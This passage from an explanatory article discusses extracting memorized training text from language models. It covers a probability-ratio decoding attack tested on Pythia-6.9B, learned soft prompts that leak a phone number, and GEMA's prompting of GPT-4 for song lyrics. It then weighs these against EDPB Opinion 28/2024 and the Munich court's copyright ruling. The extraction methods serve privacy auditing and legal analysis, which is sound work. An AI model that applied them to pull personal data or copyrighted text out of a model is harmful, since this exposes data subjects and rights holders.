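with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the token with the highest score comes next. Suppose the target gives a common word a probability of 45 percent and the word from the training text 40 percent. The reference gives them 40 and 5 percent. Greedy decoding would choose the common word. Its score is only 0.82, though, while the training word scores 1.39, because the target model finds it so much likelier than the reference does.

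The tests used passages from seven parts of the Pile, with ten-token suffixes. For Pythia-6.9B, greedy decoding got every token right in 10.5 percent of passages and exactly one token wrong in another 8.2 percent. The method recovered about 9 percent of the passages with one wrong token and almost none of those with two. It also failed on about 13 percent of the passages that greedy decoding completes correctly. By a rough calculation from these averages, it recovers 9.9 percent of all passages, slightly fewer than greedy decoding. An attacker who can check two answers could run both methods and gain a little less than one percentage point. Ten random samples or a beam of four did no better on the passages that greedy decoding misses.

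The method shows that an attacker can recover more training text from an interface that returns token probabilities than from one that returns only text, but the gain so far is small. When greedy decoding chose the wrong token for Pythia-6.9B, the right one was among the top 20 in 72 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the kind of text. A service can reduce the gain further by returning fewer probabilities, but this defence doesn't apply to open models, because anyone with the weights can see the probability of every token.

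### Large production models

Outsiders can't compute gradients for a closed commercial model, so they can't test how much a learned vector would add. Their evidence of memorization in these models comes from plain prompting. The beam-search paper cites one 2026 study, *Extracting books from production language models*.

More evidence comes from GEMA, a German music rights society, which sued OpenAI in a Munich regional court. The judgment is LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the lyrics of nine German songs by title, then for the chorus or a verse. Some requests went to customized versions of the chatbot that had been told they were experts who knew all song lyrics. Without searching the web, the chatbot returned recognizable parts of all nine texts, sometimes mixed with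 invented lines.

Nobody disputed that the lyrics of the nine songs GEMA picked were in the training data. The songs show that some training text can be extracted from a large production model with prompts anyone could type, and for that text a learned vector would add little. They can't show how much else the models had memorized, especially since popular lyrics appear on many websites.

### What a test with typed prompts leaves out

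A developer who tests a model only with typed prompts learns what users of a chat service might extract, but can understate the risk of releasing the weights. People who download the weights can train soft prompts that have no equivalent in words, so a search among typed prompts could miss a leak like the one Kim and colleagues found. Anyone with the weights can also sample without limit and remove any filter between the model and its output.

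It is unclear how much the test understates the risk. The clearest gains from learned vectors come from older models and selected passages, and a thorough test with repeated sampling and beam search would find much of the same text.

Counting the passages that individually fitted vectors reproduce leads to the opposite error, an overestimate of memorization, because such vectors also reproduce text outside the training data. An auditor who fitted one vector to each of 1,000 training passages could report all 1,000 as extractable even if the model had memorized none. Testing a single shared vector on training passages not used to fit it, and on matched text from outside the training data, avoids both errors.

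### Means reasonably likely to be used

European data protection law considers how much effort extraction would take. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) promotes consistent application of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, across countries. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) considers when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside that law. The likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must judge both likelihoods by considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

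The relevant factors include the extra information an attacker would need, the cost and time of getting it, the available technology and how the developer releases the model. The opinion notes that a public model may need more testing than one only employees can reach, because an unknown number of people could try to attack it with an unknown range of methods. It tells regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as queries. It warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

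The opinion never discusses learned vectors, though one footnote lists Zhou and colleagues' study, which used prefix tuning on the Enron emails, among about a dozen references on inferring information from models. The opinion's factors still fit these attacks fairly well. For an open model trained on the Pile, sample data is free, the methods are public and the training can take less than an hour. A regulator could reasonably count a shared soft prompt among the likely means. A vector fitted to somebody's phone number is different because the extra information needed to make it is the number itself.

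The opinion also requires the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. Kim and colleagues' soft prompt rarely worked, but when it did, the model produced the phone number on the first attempt.

### Copies in the weights

The Munich court held that the models themselves contained copies of the songs. It viewed the simple prompts only as a way of proving memorization, and it found the lyrics too long and complex for the matches to be chance.

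OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the output. To show how a user could do this, it gave the chatbot a riddle of 13 small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six. The combined answers formed lines from the choruses of two of the songs. The court accepted that users can provoke output, but found that GEMA's open questions were nothing like the riddle. A vector fitted to a song would be closer to the riddle, because its maker must supply the lyrics.

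The court also tolerated small changes. It treated the chorus of "Es schneit" as reproduced although the punctuation differed and the spelling of one word varied between repetitions. An exact-match test would not have counted that output as a copy, so measures that include near copies are closer to the court's approach.

The court went further than this case required, writing that a copy can exist even if making it perceptible takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. By that reasoning, text that a shared vector brings out of the weights could still be a copy when no typed prompt reveals it. But the court discussed proof and copying in terms of typed prompts and didn't consider learned vectors. The judgment is also not final. According to MME (2026), OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as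 pending at the higher court in Munich.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* describes a British decision that reached the opposite result for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and notes that American courts have not yet faced the question. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy in a model only if the work is easy to extract, although they consider this unsatisfactory as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits they discuss.) Under the Munich court's approach, by contrast, memorized text can be a copy however hard it is to extract.

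It is unclear whether a passage that appears only with a soft prompt would meet that second test. Training the soft prompt takes some expertise and computing power, but only one person has to do it, because anyone with the same model could load the resulting file. At 16 bits per number, a soft prompt of 100 vectors for GPT-Neo 1.3B takes up about 400 kilobytes.
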